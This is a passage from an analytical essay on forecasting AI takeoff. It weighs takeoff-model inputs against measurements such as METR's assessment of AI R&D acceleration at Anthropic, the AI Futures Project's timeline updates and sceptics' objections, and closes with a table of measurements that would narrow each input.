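Researchers could measure this by giving successive AI models the same set of research decisions and comparing their choices with those of human researchers. An AI that started at the level of the median researcher would reach about the 69th percentile after a year of progress at the lower rate, and above the 99th percentile at the higher rate. Even a small, noisy test could detect a difference of that size.

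The answers are hard to score. If the test gives credit for choices that improved benchmark results, it measures transfer and overstates validity. It needs decisions whose value became clear only after people used the resulting systems. Waiting for new cases could take longer than the 20 months between Bodkin's two dates, so the practical choice is to use old decisions with known outcomes. Those outcomes must never have been published, because an AI model might otherwise have learned them in training. AI companies hold most of the records the test would need.

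## Checking the inputs against measurements

In early 2025, a forecaster reran the FTM with newer data on AI training. In the original online version, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, the largest training runs used four to five times as much computation each year and algorithms became about three times as efficient, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year. The forecaster wanted to know when the years between wake-up and full automation, which they called "crunch time", would begin and how long they would last.

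The Crunch Time update also lowered the training requirement. The forecaster guessed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research (1% to 10% was plausible). The forecaster also put the effective compute of the best models at about 10²⁷ operations, measured against 2022 algorithms. If automating all tasks takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them, full automation would take about 2 × 10³² operations, which is 5,000 times less than Davidson's central guess.

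| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The two changes save about six and eight years separately but only about twelve together, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and for other guesses about current AI, the forecaster gave a central date of 2027 or 2028, with an aggressive case of 2026, a conservative case of 2035 and a mean of 2030.

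Takeoff also shortened from four years to about two. AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks between 2036 and 2040 in the original version and between 2026 and 2028 in the updated one. Spending on chips mattered much less. Raising the growth of that spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year made takeoff happen only about four months sooner.

Of these changes, only the growth rates came from measurements. The 2.5% figure was a judgement, and the training requirement depends even more on the assumed gap. If AI could do 1% of tasks at 10²⁷ operations, a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude puts full automation at 3 × 10³¹ operations, and a gap of 8 puts it at 10³⁵. Data on current AI fix the lower end of that scale but do little to constrain the upper end.

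Even a good measurement can be consistent with more than one combination of inputs. To reproduce the threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, the forecaster kept returns to software research at 1.25 and raised the growth of research effort to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The forecaster could have matched the same figure by leaving research effort growing at roughly 20% a year and raising the returns to 6. The two settings imply very different takeoffs, and choosing between them requires a separate measurement of research effort.

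### How far one measurement can narrow a forecast

Measuring one input can reduce the uncertainty in takeoff time only so far, because the other inputs remain uncertain. Suppose the ranges in Davidson's slides, 1 to 8 OOMs for the gap and 0.5 to 2 OOMs a year for the speed, are 90% ranges for two independent inputs that each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the square of the spread in takeoff time is the sum of the squares of the spreads in the gap and the speed.

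| What researchers learn | Longest plausible takeoff divided by the shortest |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 12 |
| The exact speed | 8 |
| The exact gap | 4 |
| Enough to halve the logarithmic range of each | 3.5 |

Two rough measurements of different inputs narrow the forecast more than one perfect measurement of either.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The Crunch Time forecaster expected AI to be able to do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, but thought that overall progress would barely speed up before 2028. The most direct test of that expectation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen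 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

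| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

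The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. The internal models make that argument hard to sustain.

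METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. New kinds of model can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and credited it to reasoning models.

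The assessment has several weaknesses, most of which METR itself lists:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80%.
- The historical pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.
- Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.
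- The link between benchmark scores and ability in the wider world is uncertain.
- One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR also judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's and METR's estimates draw on much of the same internal data, so their agreement adds less confidence than two separate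 measurements would.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Takeoff models calculate the pace of progress from researchers' productivity, so checking that input against a measured pace requires converting the pace back into productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains why AI must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two.

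Effective compute grows through better software and larger training runs, and METR found no extra growth from larger runs. If software supplied half of the earlier growth, it must now improve three times as fast for total growth to double, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Software progress also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone multiplies progress by only √2, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra converts a two- to threefold speed-up in software into a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of today's labour speed-up to perhaps tenfold.

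Direct evidence on researchers' productivity varies widely.

| Evidence | Speed-up of researchers' work |
|---|---|
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12-fold |
| Cotra's calculation from the pace of progress | 4- to 10-fold |
| An eightfold rise in code output | 2.3- to 2.9-fold |
| What OpenAI researchers would give up to keep the latest AI | About 1.3-fold |

The third row comes from a July note by METR (2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding and code output rises eightfold, the simplest formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. METR gets 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also write longer programs than a person would for the same purpose. If its code is twice as long, useful output has risen only fourfold, and the speed-up falls to 2.

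Staff surveys are the weakest of these sources. When Anthropic relied on one in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR treats the later polls, in which employees responded with emoji, as very loose evidence.

The conversion from faster labour to faster AI progress matters as much as the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that a fourfold speed-up of labour makes AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Evidence of a true fourfold speed-up would cut the post's median wait for an automated coder from 4 years to about 1.3. At the time, the estimate of the actual speed-up was about 1.55 times.

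### From the measurement to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough way to get this number is to take 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 for the ends of METR's range, and 1.3 for the estimate that includes all developers.

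The result surprised the team because in August, even their most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. After the update, every forecaster on the team thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would exist before 2028.

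To refit the inputs, they filtered the model's simulations:

1. They kept the existing equations and the existing distribution for every input.
2. They selected the runs in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress matched the estimate for November 2026.
3. They read the new forecast from those runs alone.

This kind of filter changes all the inputs together, because only certain combinations can produce the observed pace. The clearest shift is in research taste. In the median selected run, AI's taste already matches that of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is higher than in the team's simple extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues also looked for particular inputs or equations that could explain the model's error, but reached no firm conclusion.

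They compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up for each point on the capability index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks continue | Late 2027 |
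| Growth in self-reported productivity continues | Mid-2028 |

The comparison shows roughly how much of the shift came from the measurement and how much from the model's form. Kokotajlo's earlier median was around the end of 2028. Extending recent growth in research taste, with no further acceleration from automation, brings that date forward by about 15 to 17 months. The filtered model brings it forward by another five to seven months because it starts from a higher level of taste and lets AI's growing contribution speed up later progress. The measured change of pace therefore accounts for most of the shift. But even the simple extrapolation relies on the model's scale for taste and on an assumption about how much taste a superhuman researcher needs, neither of which METR measured.

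A second measurement would help determine how quickly AI's contribution is growing. Lifland and colleagues found that adding a 1.2-fold speed-up for May 2026 to the filter gives later dates, because it implies slower growth than the selected runs usually have. From May to November, the extra progress due to AI would have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 of the historical pace, doubling every 3.3 months. If the November speed-up were 1.3-fold, as the data from all developers suggest, instead of 1.7-fold, the extra progress would double only about every ten months.

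If an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, the equations may be wrong, and filtering for the few runs that fit cannot correct them. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a rival set of equations under which the observation had a 40% chance. After seeing the observation, the forecaster should give the rival equations more than a 50% chance. Forecasters should therefore rely less on the old model to interpret more surprising measurements.

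The project's earlier revisions also mixed measurement and judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the forecast date for the automated coder moved earlier that quarter. Newer data on time horizons led Kokotajlo to cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new doubling time.

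*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. No measurement has settled the required horizon, which is one reason *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up coding.

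That method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, so it needs a good estimate of the present speed-up. Kokotajlo's median for August was a speed-up of 2, but the AI Futures Project noted evidence for values as low as 1.04 and an Anthropic survey with an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 adds 4.6 doublings to the forecast, while starting from 4 removes 1.6.

### Uneven automation at OpenAI

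An average speed-up doesn't show the large differences between tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

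These figures are relevant to two of the FTM's inputs, the gap between partial and full automation and the bottleneck from unautomated tasks. Suppose a project is split equally between monitoring and serving code, and an AI success saves all of a person's time while a failure saves none. People still have to do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the serving code, or 48% of the total. If they can move freely between the two kinds of work, the project goes about twice as fast. If separate specialists do each kind and the project takes as long as its slower half, it goes only 1.3 times as fast, and automating monitoring completely would not speed it up further.

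AI agents could take a long time to master the last few tasks even if progress is steady. If their odds of success rise by the same factor every month, going from completing 90% of these tasks to 99% takes about as long as going from 46% to 90%. Anyone who models AI as mastering the remaining tasks soon after it can do most of them needs a reason to expect a faster finish than this.

Success rates like these are an imperfect guide to automation. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Tasks of two to four hours also leave out the longest projects. OpenAI warned in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind measures of this kind.

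### The sceptics' case

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first largely endorsed METR's findings and then came to think that forecasters had revised their forecasts too far. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If experiment compute were running at twice its trend, Greenblatt's model implies 1.24 times the usual progress even if AI helped no more than before. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, whereas METR allows only a fifth for all causes other than AI.

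Tadepalli expects the extra compute because a company whose researchers become more productive gains by giving them more experiments to run. AI would still be the original cause, but the distinction matters for a forecast because a company can move chips from other work to experiments only until none are left to move.

Another objection is that the reported productivity gains imply implausible choices. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the latest AI, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The question compared the latest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so it understates the benefit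 over having no AI. Asking about trade-offs is still better than asking researchers to estimate a multiple, because they have to weigh AI against something whose value they know.

METR's estimate also covers only one company. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. This is weak evidence against a large effect from AI, since a company can catch up for other reasons, such as having more chips. The estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, is a stronger reason for caution.

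The objection most relevant to takeoff is that METR measured tasks with clear specifications, not open-ended work. Its result doesn't measure how quickly an AI that excels at AI research would come to excel at everything else. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect this step to be the slow one, because AI would need data from many other fields. The AI Futures Project's model treats it as one more stage of AI research. A forecaster could accept METR's estimate in full and expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner, without changing their estimate of the time from there to TED-AI.

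People who accept the direction of the update still disagree about its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that, under exponential growth, small errors in the estimated acceleration lead to very different dates. The sceptics' arguments cast more doubt on AI's share of the acceleration than on whether acceleration occurred. A range of about 1.1 to 1.7 for AI's contribution reflects the public evidence better than 1.7 alone.

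### Which measurement would narrow each input

The most useful records are inside AI companies, and METR's experience shows that access alone does not make them public. People without that access could run some of the tests on publicly available models.

| Input | Measurement that would narrow it most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirements | Share of a fixed sample of paid tasks that successive models can do, set against their effective compute | The upper end stays an extrapolation until AI does most of the sample |
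| Effective FLOP gap | Extra effective compute needed for each further tenth of that sample | The hardest tasks are often the hardest to score |
| Parallelisation penalty | Progress on one research problem by groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 AI agents | Well-defined problems may divide up more easily than real research |
| Returns to software research | Quarterly figures for software efficiency, human labour, AI labour and experiments, each counted separately | Companies treat these figures as trade secrets |
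| Relative ease of automating AI research | One model's success on tasks of equal length from AI research and from other occupations | Developers train their models heavily on AI research |
| Bottleneck from unautomated tasks | Time to finish whole projects as AI takes over more of their parts | Companies choose different projects as AI improves |
| Trading training for running time | Scores of one model at several lengths of thinking, beside those of models with more training | The benefit may differ greatly between tasks |
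| Substitution between labour and compute | Progress of research teams that receive random amounts of each | Cost |
| Growth of research taste | Choices by successive models in past research decisions with unpublished outcomes | The value of a decision can take years to become clear |
| Manufacturing and training delays | Dates of design, first production and first large training run for each generation of chips | AI may shorten the delays after the measurement |
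| Growth of investment | Yearly spending on AI chips, on experiments and on running AI researchers | Company accounts seldom separate the three |
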